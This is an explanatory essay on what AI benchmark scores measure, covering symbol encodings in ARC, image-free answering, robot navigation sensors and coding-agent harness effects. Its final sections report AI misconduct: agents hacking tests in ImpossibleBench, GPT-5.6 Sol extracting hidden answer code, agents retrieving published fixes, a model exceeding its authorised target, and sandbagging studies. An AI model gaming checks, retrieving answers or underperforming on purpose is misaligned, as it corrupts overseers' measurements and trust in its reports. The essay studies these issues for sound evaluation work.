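In a preliminary test of a later model, GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". On the original ARC puzzles, accuracy in two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%. The researchers think the model has overfitted to the digits through training on ARC puzzles. That is plausible, but rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read. Either way, the usual score depends partly on an encoding that was supposed to be arbitrary.

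Some of the same researchers ran a much larger test in *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026). They generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids per puzzle. The best of the eight open-weight reasoning models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. One correct grid is therefore weak evidence that a model has found a general rule, which supports the earlier finding about digits.

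The eight models averaged 31% on the new puzzles and 54% on the original ones. Mondorf and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen the originals, which have been public since 2023. The new puzzles also differ in form. Counting was a strength in the earlier study, where o3 solved 80% of the counting puzzles with digits and people solved 61% with pictures. No model solved more than 34% of the new counting puzzles. In the originals, the solver usually draws the count as a separate bar, whereas in the new puzzles it draws stripes over the input grid.

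Mondorf and colleagues also found signs of real abstraction inside the models. In 73% of comparisons in one layer of Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving, had more similar internal representations than puzzles that required different operations. Chance would give 50%. For puzzles that shared one of the 16 concepts, the figure was 64%. All of this work used digits, without pictures or Python, so the collapse on pictures has still been shown only for models from 2025.

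### Questions without their images

Evaluators can also remove a sensor altogether. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, took six benchmarks of image and video understanding and put the questions to Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 without the images. Models in this position often describe an image they never received, which the researchers call a mirage. They define the mirage score as

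accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top.

The mirage score, which divides a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, doesn't correct for guessing. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 got 43.9% right without the images and 65.5% with them, for a mirage score of 0.67. Random guessing would get 20% right. Subtracting that from both figures lowers the ratio to (43.9 − 20)/(65.5 − 20) = 0.53, which is still high for a test of vision.

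Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models and three benchmarks, this left 23–26% of the questions and changed the order of the models on two of the benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university subjects, GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 76.0% to 68.0% before the cleaning and trailed it by 67.1% to 68.2% afterwards.

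The cleaned scores also need careful interpretation. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, so the method would delete about half of a benchmark even if every question required the image. Every model's answer without the image was wrong on the questions that remain, so a model that repeated those answers would score zero. The method therefore penalises reliance on text as well as removing its benefit, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned version of MicroVQA, a five-option microscopy benchmark, below the 20% expected from guessing.

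Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, found that models could guess the correct answer much less often. They collected 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each, including one based on the image alone. Six small open-weight models answered 40–69% of the original questions correctly with the image and 5–9% without it. Across the original and new questions, accuracy without the image was roughly 1–9%.

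This is compatible with the 70–80% that Asadi and colleagues found. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so few of these questions can have come with a short list of answers. The models were also smaller, and some may have declined to answer without an image, which counts as a mistake.

### What a no-sensor baseline proves

A score achieved without the sensor sets only a lower limit on the blind rate, the score that is possible without it, because another system may guess better. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models they compared it with, even though those models had the images, and it beat radiologists by more than ten points on average. Blind scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks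 when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image.

A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right without images and 90 with them. It may answer 70 from the text and look at the image only for the rest, or it may look every time. Either behavior could produce these scores. To tell the difference, an evaluator can alter the image so that the correct answer changes, and check whether the model's answer changes with it.

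In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) used POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in a picture. They replaced the object with something unrelated, so the correct answer became "no". Six models still answered "yes" in 27–63% of cases, apparently because the rest of the scene suggested the original object.

A low score without the image shows that a benchmark requires the image, but the benchmark may not require much of it. Without images, the seven models that Lan and colleagues tested on POPE fell from 94–98% to 50–57%, where chance is 50%. A vision-language model converts a picture into a sequence of image tokens, and deleting a random 75% of them lowered the accuracy of two of the models by only about three points. Those tokens had already passed through an encoder that mixes information from different parts of the picture, so the remaining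 quarter may have held traces of the rest. When Lan and colleagues blacked out 75% of the picture itself, accuracy fell by 14–19 points, to 76–81%, which is still far above chance. An evaluator who wants to test perception of fine detail needs questions that a model can't answer from a rough impression of the scene.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for internal signs of guessing in two open models that were given the image. They labelled an answer as mirage-like if it closely matched the answer the model gave without the image. Linear classifiers predicted this label from the model's internal activations with 57–75% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The label is imperfect because a model that uses the image may still reach the answer it would have given without it. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that some mirages come directly from the text while others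 involve a false image that the model forms internally.

### Systems that move and click

In an older case from robotics, researchers eventually worked out what the missing sensor had been contributing. In point-goal navigation, a simulated robot must reach a point such as "5 metres north, 10 metres east" of its start in an unfamiliar building. In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained agents for 2.5 billion steps with a depth camera and a perfect GPS and compass signal. The agents failed in about one of every 1,000 validation episodes.

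*The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports that navigation agents' success rate fell from 99.6% to 0.3% when their GPS and compass sensor was removed and the simulator added realistic noise to the camera and the robot's movements. Because several things changed at once, the drop alone doesn't show which of them mattered.

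Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022), in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, separated the effects of the noise and the missing signal. They trained an agent with the noise but with the signal restored, and it succeeded 99.8% of the time, so noise was not the obstacle. They then trained a second network to estimate how far the robot had moved and turned between successive camera frames, and fed these estimates to the navigation policy in place of the signal, without retraining the policy. With better training methods, more data and a larger network, success without the signal rose from 64% to 96% on the validation set, and their system reached 94% in the public challenge. The robot could find a route but had been failing because it lost track of where it was.

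The 96% also shows that the camera provides enough information to succeed at least that often, so missing information can't explain the 0.3%. The challenge's organisers later dropped this version of the task. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) explains that even an agent with a perfect signal could reach only 0.76 on the main measure, which multiplies success by path efficiency. Partsey and colleagues had reached 0.74.

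The signal makes the test unfair if the test is meant to measure whether a robot can get around a building on its own, because keeping track of its position is part of that ability. If the test is meant to measure route-finding, keeping track of position is an access skill, meaning one that is needed to take the test but isn't being measured, and the signal makes up for a lack of it.

Computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software for a user, are harder to compare because their usual inputs carry different information. One agent may receive a screenshot, while another receives the accessibility tree, a text outline of buttons, fields and labels that browsers and operating systems provide for screen readers. On an airline's website, the tree may list forty buttons labelled "seat" without indicating which are by a window, which the screenshot shows. The tree may also include a menu item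 that is missing from the screenshot because it is off the screen. A higher score with one input could therefore reflect the choice of tasks as much as the agent's ability to read a screen.

Changing the input often changes the available actions too. An agent with a screenshot typically clicks on a point, whereas an agent with the tree can select a button by its number without any risk of missing it. To isolate the sensor's effect, an evaluator could add each button's coordinates to the tree and require both agents to click on a point. Separately reporting tasks for which only one input contains the necessary information would also help.

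### Perception failures and reasoning failures

The navigation researchers found the fault by replacing one component at a time. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, which tested older models on ARC-style puzzles. A model first described each picture separately, so that no description could draw on other pictures. It then tried to solve the puzzle using both the pictures and the descriptions. On Mini-ARC, which uses small grids, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8% to 20%. On ACRE, a test of which objects make a board light up, the weaker model LLaVA-1.5 scored 22% alone, 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o alone scored 93%.

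Wang and colleagues seem to go too far in attributing gains from a model's own descriptions entirely to better perception. They prompted the model to look for things such as objects, colours and shapes, which may have done some of the abstraction for it. Writing a description also gives the model more steps in which to work.

They also classified failures by hand, and the results show that perception errors can hide reasoning errors. GPT-4o failed 44 of 50 sampled Mini-ARC puzzles, and they attributed 39 of those failures to perception. With descriptions, it made 15 fewer perception errors but eight more reasoning errors, so it solved only seven more puzzles. Reasoning errors rose because they assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. When a model misread a picture, this method couldn't show whether it would have reasoned correctly had it read the picture correctly.

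The same difficulty arises with grid sizes in ConceptARC. Beger and colleagues found visual errors in 49% of o3's answers to picture puzzles, even with Python, and in 77% of Gemini's. Typical errors were wrong grid dimensions, slightly misplaced objects and confused colour codes. Yet 97% of o3's grids matched the rule it had stated. Suppose o3 states the intended rule and applies it faithfully to a 9-by-9 test grid, but returns ten rows. That looks like a perception failure. But if o3 had misread the example grids in the same way, it might have inferred a wrong rule, and a judge would probably have attributed the error to its reasoning.

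An evaluator can ask the model to copy the picture into digits before solving the puzzle. If the copy has ten rows, the model has misread the picture. The evaluator can then state the correct size in the prompt, or supply the whole grid correctly, and run the puzzle again. If the model now succeeds, the misreading is enough to explain the failure, and if it still fails, something else was wrong too. Supplying digits could let the model use the colour-code shortcut, so the evaluator should check the stated rule or use symbols that have no natural order. The evaluator can also compare the original answer with the model's faulty copy, because an answer that would be right for the ten-row grid is evidence of sound reasoning.

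A model can also add an extra row while writing its answer. In the "clean up" puzzles, the solver has to remove stray cells and reproduce everything else, which usually means writing out a large grid. o3 solved 47% of these puzzles with digits and Python, while people solved 89% with pictures. The evaluator can test for copying errors by giving the model a grid in digits and asking for an exact copy. If the copy has an extra row, a better sensor won't fix the problem.

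## What do scores show when tools or the surrounding software change?

An action tool can help with copying errors where a better sensor can't. If the harness lets the model change the original grid with a line of code, the model no longer has to write out every cell. Most experiments on such changes use coding agents, which are language models whose harness lets them read files, run commands and edit code.

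### What a harness determines

A harness assembles the text that the model sees before each step, so it determines what information the model has. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared three coding harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. The instructions and tool descriptions that accompany every step take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. The harnesses also differ in how much of a long conversation they keep. As a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, Claude Code and OpenCode compress the history and lose some detail. mini-SWE-agent keeps everything until the window overflows, and then the run ends.

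A model's tools determine what it can do, but adding tools doesn't always let it do more. mini-SWE-agent provides only a command line, while the other two add tools for finding and editing files. Since a model can also do both from the command line, the extra tools mostly save effort. Liu and Han removed the editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the command line in another, and each time Claude Opus 5's score on 45 hard tasks changed by at most one task. Web search is different because it gives the model new information.

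The harness also has to turn the model's replies into actions. mini-SWE-agent looks for a block of commands in each reply, so if a model only describes the right command in a sentence, nothing runs. Parsing therefore limits what a model can do if it can't keep to the format.

Rules about retrying and stopping mainly control how much effort the model puts in. If a reply reaches the length limit, Claude Code asks the model to continue and OpenCode doesn't. Some harnesses stop when the model reports that a task is finished, while others run checks first. A retry can also give the model information, since it often sees an error message before it tries again. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which classifies coding agents by their source code, argues that these design choices depend on one another, so researchers can't evaluate them in isolation.

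### Tools that do part of the tested work

On a mathematics test, a code interpreter does the calculation and often the search through cases. The model has to write a correct program and judge what the output establishes, which a test on paper doesn't require. Suppose a problem asks how many ways dominoes can cover a 2-by-n strip. A program counts 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 ways for lengths 1 to 5, and the model recognises the Fibonacci numbers. If the test checks only the final answer and doesn't require a proof, the model gets full credit without showing that the pattern continues.

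A score from a single setup can't show how much a tool contributed. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math, and GPT-5.5 about 75%. The research group Epoch AI measured both scores using one standard harness.

Tools can make a large difference to scores on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 requests about real PDF documents. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Fable 5 passed 29.8% of the requests in the basic setup, 72.7% with an internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* lists the 29.8% as a vision score without tools. With Python, a model may extract a table's text from the file instead of reading it from an image of the page. The 87.6% is useful to an office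 that wants its documents processed, but it is a poor measure of how well the model sees.

Web search has a similar effect on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions at the limits of human knowledge. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a digest of Anthropic's model card, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has since replaced, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. With search, the model doesn't have to remember a fact, but it does have to choose a query, decide which page to trust and notice when a search has failed. If the exam is meant to measure what a model knows, the score without tools is the relevant one.

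The 7.9-point difference reflects more than search, because the version with tools could also run code and work through up to 3 million tokens, with the harness compressing the history every 50,000. It is also a net figure, so the tools may have helped the model answer more than 7.9% of the questions while causing it to miss others it would have answered correctly without them.

Search can also lead a model to the answers. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model check the transcripts for retrieved answers, and marked confirmed cases wrong. Such precautions are necessary. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports eight cases in which agents found online the official answers to AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of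 their attempts to repair a bug. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

Sometimes the surrounding software changes which model answers. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 59.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, a figure Labellerr reproduces. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives 53% for a test in which the model refused 9% of the questions. If every refusal counted as wrong, Fable 5 got 58% of the remaining questions right (53/91), which is close to Anthropic's figure. But Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with a safety mechanism that can pass flagged questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which it did in about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index. A score that includes those answers measures the combined performance of both models and the rule for switching between them. Fable 5 ranked first in the index with the older model's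 answers included, but its standing dropped significantly where evaluators scored refusals as failures.

A harness can also do all the work that a benchmark is meant to test. In ComtradeBench, an agent collects trade records from a simulated data service that produces errors and duplicates. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points on it, while a simple script with no language model got 96.8. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, which were the skills the benchmark was supposed to test. The scoring software also never compared the records with the true ones, so invented records scored as well as correct ones.

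The researchers then left these steps to the models and checked their output against the correct records. In the original harness, seven models had submitted identical files on a task with duplicate records. In the new harness, their scores on it ranged from 0 to 1. However, the models now also had to write out all the cleaned records themselves, an access skill much like copying a grid. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B scored zero on every task in a wider test, which Zhang, Motaali and colleagues attribute to trouble writing out the records, not to bad decisions.

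### Harness gaps and rerun noise

When the tools do roughly the same job, the effect of the harness is harder to establish. A widely quoted example comes from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks from real software projects. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in the SEAL harness. They took these figures from a leaderboard published by Morph, a software vendor, and they acknowledge that such public results can't isolate the cause of a difference.

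They also ran their own experiment, with three models, three harnesses and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of bug fixes. The most basic harness had no compression, retries or checks, and the most elaborate had all of them. Moving from the first to the second raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while the models differed by 2.5 to 5 points within any one harness. This is limited evidence that harnesses matter more than models, because they chose models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and designed the harnesses to be far apart. They also count six cases in which two models swapped ranks between two harnesses, but three of the six depend on a difference of half a point, which is one attempt in 200.

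The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers many more combinations. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service, making 21,730 attempts in total. On two of the benchmarks, they compared a harness built for the task with a general-purpose one. Models scored higher with the specialised harness in 11 of 12 comparisons on a short version of SWE-bench Verified and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce published research. Some gaps were large. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores on the shorter SWE-bench, which were 68% with the specialised harness and 34% with the general-purpose one. A general-purpose harness is therefore not a neutral way to measure a model.

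On a web-navigation benchmark in the same dataset, Claude models did better with Browser-Use, which automates a browser, and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. One Browser-Use run cost nine times as much as a SeeAct run, and their accuracy differed by two points, but the runs also used different models. Kapoor and colleagues found plain mistakes in harnesses too. On AssistantBench, an agent that can't find an answer is supposed to leave its reply blank, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as false. Some models returned an explanation, which the scoring software counted as wrong.

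*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) was designed to compare harnesses. It ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models. For Qwen3.8-27B it was 39.2 points, from 25.9 in a harness called Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. Much of the gap for the other nine models comes from one weak harness, Nanobot, which came last for six of the ten models. Without Nanobot, the gaps for the three GPT-5.6 models are only 2.6 to 3.3 points. The harnesses' average scores over all models and tasks, including a smaller set with images, range from 59.7 to 66.3. Other papers quote a larger spread of 23.8 points, apparently from an earlier version with six harnesses.

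The measured effect of changing the harness also depends on which score is used. GLM-5.3's average score varied by 8.5 points across harnesses, while the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 13.5 points.

Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the gaps they report include random variation between runs. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. The best and worst of seven harnesses would therefore probably be several points apart even if all seven were equally good.

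Liu and Han compared the effect of changing the harness with this variation. They ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, a typical change of harness altered the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. A change of model altered 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could show that eight of twelve differences between harnesses were smaller than 5 points. No harness was consistently best.

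A single run could easily have led to a different conclusion. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run on the larger set. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, no difference was significant.

A smaller study supports the same conclusion. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and the confidence intervals included zero for all but the largest gap. This is weak evidence that the harnesses are equally good, because a comparison on so few tasks can miss a large effect. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

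Vats and Golev also found that each harness produced its own pattern of failures, which was similar for both models. Goose runs failed mostly from faulty reasoning, OpenHands-SDK runs from poor checking or running out of turns, and OpenCode runs from idling until time ran out. Two harnesses can therefore produce similar scores even when the model fails for different reasons in each.

Results from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, are even less certain. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested three models in four harnesses, with 15 tasks for each combination of model and harness. Changing the harness moved a model's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the researchers note that chance variation in a single attempt is about as large. The data are too limited to show whether some harnesses suit certain models better than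 others.

### What makes the harness matter

How close a model comes to filling its context window explains some of the disagreement between these studies. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in two versions of one coding harness on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The basic version kept the full history and stopped when the window was full. The managed version shortened old tool results, interrupted repeated failures and corrected a few predictable command errors.

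| Context window (tokens) | Solved with the full history | Solved with the managed history |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The version with managed history helped a great deal when the window was small, but made no difference when there was plenty of space. Lewis ran each version once per task, so some of the changes are noise. But in the smallest window, the model solved 34 tasks only with the managed version and five only with the basic one, a difference far too lopsided to be chance. Three other models also solved more tasks with the managed version in that window.

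Shortened results contain less information than full ones, so by Blackwell's theorem an ideal policy with unlimited room could not gain from the shortening. Shortening helps because it frees space. In the smallest context window, the model took about twice as many steps with the managed history, because the basic version often ran out of room first. By changing the information the model had, the harness also changed how much work it did. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of interrupting repeated failures.

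Longer tasks increase this pressure. Some require so much reading that the window fills before the model has edited anything. With the managed version, it would take more than twice as much reading for half of the runs to end that way. But this pressure doesn't always lower a model's score. In Liu and Han's study, mini-SWE-agent overflowed the window on 11 of the 45 hardest tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, but the other harnesses failed most of those tasks too.

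A model's ability to meet the harness's format matters most for small models. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested five harnesses on 18 tasks that require an agent to produce files. The four main models had 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Average scores differed by 0.56 to 0.82 between the best and worst harness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best was always Mingbird, which Wang and Huang built themselves.

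mini-SWE-agent was usually the worst, and its format was the main reason. The largest of the four models broke the format so often that the harness ended 16 of its 18 runs with an error. It averaged 0.15 there and 0.97 in Mingbird, so the lower score is almost useless as a measure of whether the model can do the work. Without mini-SWE-agent, the gap between harnesses for this model falls from 0.82 to 0.34. Size alone doesn't decide who can meet the format. A slightly smaller model from another family never triggered the error, and the much larger models that Liu and Han tested did about as well in mini-SWE-agent as in the other harnesses.

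Small models also get stuck repeating failed commands. In a harness called pi, the smallest model tried to list a directory 274 times, nearly always with the same faulty command, until the context window was full. In Mingbird, which blocks repeated calls and provides a separate tool for listing directories, it scored 0.79 on the same task. When Wang and Huang switched off one of the blocking rules, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.41. Scores at that size are very noisy, however, and rerunning a single task changes its score by 0.37 on average. The files the model produced are better evidence of the rule's effect. On eight tasks it produced a required file only with the rule on, and there were no tasks where it did so only with the rule off.

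The blocking rule removes an obstacle if the test is meant to measure whether a model can write a correct report. But noticing that a command keeps failing is part of working independently, so in a test of independent work, the harness does part of the task for the model.

A harness's limits can lower larger models' scores too. On Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. In 34 attempts, OpenCode cut off a reply at the length limit and did not ask the model to continue, and 33 of those attempts failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This suggests that the limit had lowered the score, though the increase was not statistically significant. But on the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.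 In Harness-Bench, Qwen3.8-27B did better in OpenCode than in any of the other six harnesses. A harness that lowers a model's score on one set of tasks may therefore work well for the same model on another.

Token use and cost differ between harnesses more reliably than pass rates do. Vats and Golev found up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task. In Liu and Han's study, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much to run in Claude Code as in OpenCode. It succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference well within chance. The harness sends the history again at every step, so total token use depends on the fixed instructions, how much history the harness keeps and the number of steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, despite that harness's short instructions, because it took 141 steps there and 104 in Claude Code. A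 generous token budget keeps these differences from affecting pass rates, but if a benchmark set a tight limit, the harness that uses more tokens would run out first, and the same model would appear less able in it.

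## What does a score mean when the system pursues a different objective?

A token limit can also distort a score if nobody tells the system about it. The system then has no reason to save tokens, so it may run out on a task it could have finished within the limit, and the evaluator may conclude that it can't do the task.

A score reflects ability only if the system was trying to do what the evaluator scored. A parent who loses at chess to a six-year-old isn't necessarily a weak player, and an animal that ignores a food reward in an experiment may not be hungry. With AI systems, this condition fails if the system doesn't know the objective, pursues a proxy such as passing an automatic check, or knows the objective but holds back. Any of these can lower a score, and pursuing a proxy can also raise it.

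### Objectives the system doesn't know

Suppose an agent has to find the exit of a maze, and its score is the length of the shortest route divided by the number of steps it took. The shortest route is 20 steps. An agent that checks every side passage takes 40 steps and scores 0.5. If the instructions say only "find the exit", checking every passage is sensible. An agent with the same skill that knew extra steps lowered the score might take 25 steps and score 0.8. Some benchmarks reward efficiency. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, using fewer actions earns a higher score.

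Whether an unstated goal undermines a test depends on what the test is meant to measure. A benchmark for office assistants may leave goals vague on purpose, because working out what a client wants is part of the job. Inferring the goal is then a target skill. In a route-finding test, inferring the scoring rule is only an access skill, so the evaluator should state the rule.

Systems can also misinterpret a stated goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to arrange blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. The models needed a nudge to reliably take into account that their first arrangement might not be the best one. Without it, their low scores would have looked like poor problem-solving. Everitt and colleagues add that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish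 promptly, which conflicts with doing a task very precisely.

### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

The best-known demonstration of a proxy objective is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, rewarding them only for reaching a coin. Each agent started on the left of the level, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, past enemies and obstacles. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. They still avoided the obstacles, so their skills had survived the change, but they had apparently learned to go right instead of to get the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

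No score on the original levels could have revealed the difference, because going right always led to the coin. Even the score on the changed levels is easy to misread as partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a later version of the experiment, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin's position was random. A baseline agent that ignored the coin still ran into it in 55.50% of levels. The 3.6-point difference could come from the standard agent being better at staying alive.

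These results don't show whether the agent could have fetched a coin from elsewhere in the level, since it never tried. Langosco and colleagues trained new agents with the coin in a random place in 2% of the levels, and these agents were much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels were enough for an agent to learn to collect them anywhere. So the training method can produce an agent with the right goal and the necessary skill, but that doesn't show what the original agent could do.

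### Agents that satisfy the checker

Coding agents can earn a high score by making the tests pass without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Each agent got a programming problem from ImpossibleBench, in which one of the visible tests expects a wrong answer, so every correct program fails it. The instructions prohibited special treatment of test inputs and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Honest agents would fail the faulty test or report it. An agent could cheat, for example, by writing code that returns the wrong answer for that one input.

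Passing the faulty test can't be evidence of skill at the stated task, and the instructions were explicit, so agents that passed are unlikely to have misunderstood what was asked. Ranking agents by the number of tests they passed would put the cheating agents first.

In ordinary tasks, it is harder to tell a proxy objective from a lack of skill. *SpecBench* (2026) contains 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to a whole operating-system kernel. Visible tests check each feature separately, and hidden tests check whether the features work together. All the frontier agents do almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but a lack of skill could also produce it. An honest programmer's features may also fail when combined,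 especially in a long program, and weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if they lacked skill. The gap shows that the visible tests overstate how well the programs work, but it doesn't show why they do.

Cheating can make it impossible to settle on a single score. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people need, at which it succeeds half the time. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports three estimates:

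| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these results a robust measurement. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gives a useful figure for honest work completed, but it understates ability if the model could have done some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes assumes the model could have done all of those tasks honestly. Excluding them works only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks, and in this case excluding them removed the data for several of the longest tasks.

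Newer models may behave differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Comparing the two models' scores on a benchmark with exploitable tests would therefore mix a difference in ability with a difference in what the models do when they get stuck.

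### Deliberate underperformance

A system that knows the objective may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could detect it. One team trained two of five models to underperform on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify them. At first the second team missed one of the two and wrongly suspected all of the other three. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full scores, but it sometimes raised the other models' scores too. A rise after such training therefore shows that the earlier score was too low, but the cause may be an unfamiliar answer format, for example, rather than sandbagging. The researchers trained the models directly to underperform, and a model that developed this behavior in some other way might be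 easier or harder to detect.

A multiple-choice score far below chance can also be a sign of sandbagging. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 right answers, and the chance of getting ten or fewer is about one in 7,000. Someone who scores that low almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. Neuropsychologists use this reasoning to detect patients who feign impairment. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small language models instructed to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A score near chance therefore doesn't rule out sandbagging.

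This matters most when a developer uses a low score as evidence that a model is safe. A high score on a sound test shows that the model has at least that much ability, but a low score shows a lack of ability only if the evaluator has tried hard to get more out of the model. Once someone suspects a model of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, the suspicion is hard to dispel. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz raised the possibility of sandbagging after the model's biology scores fell slightly, though he acknowledged this was mostly a general worry. A small fall could equally be noise.

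### Capability as success when trying

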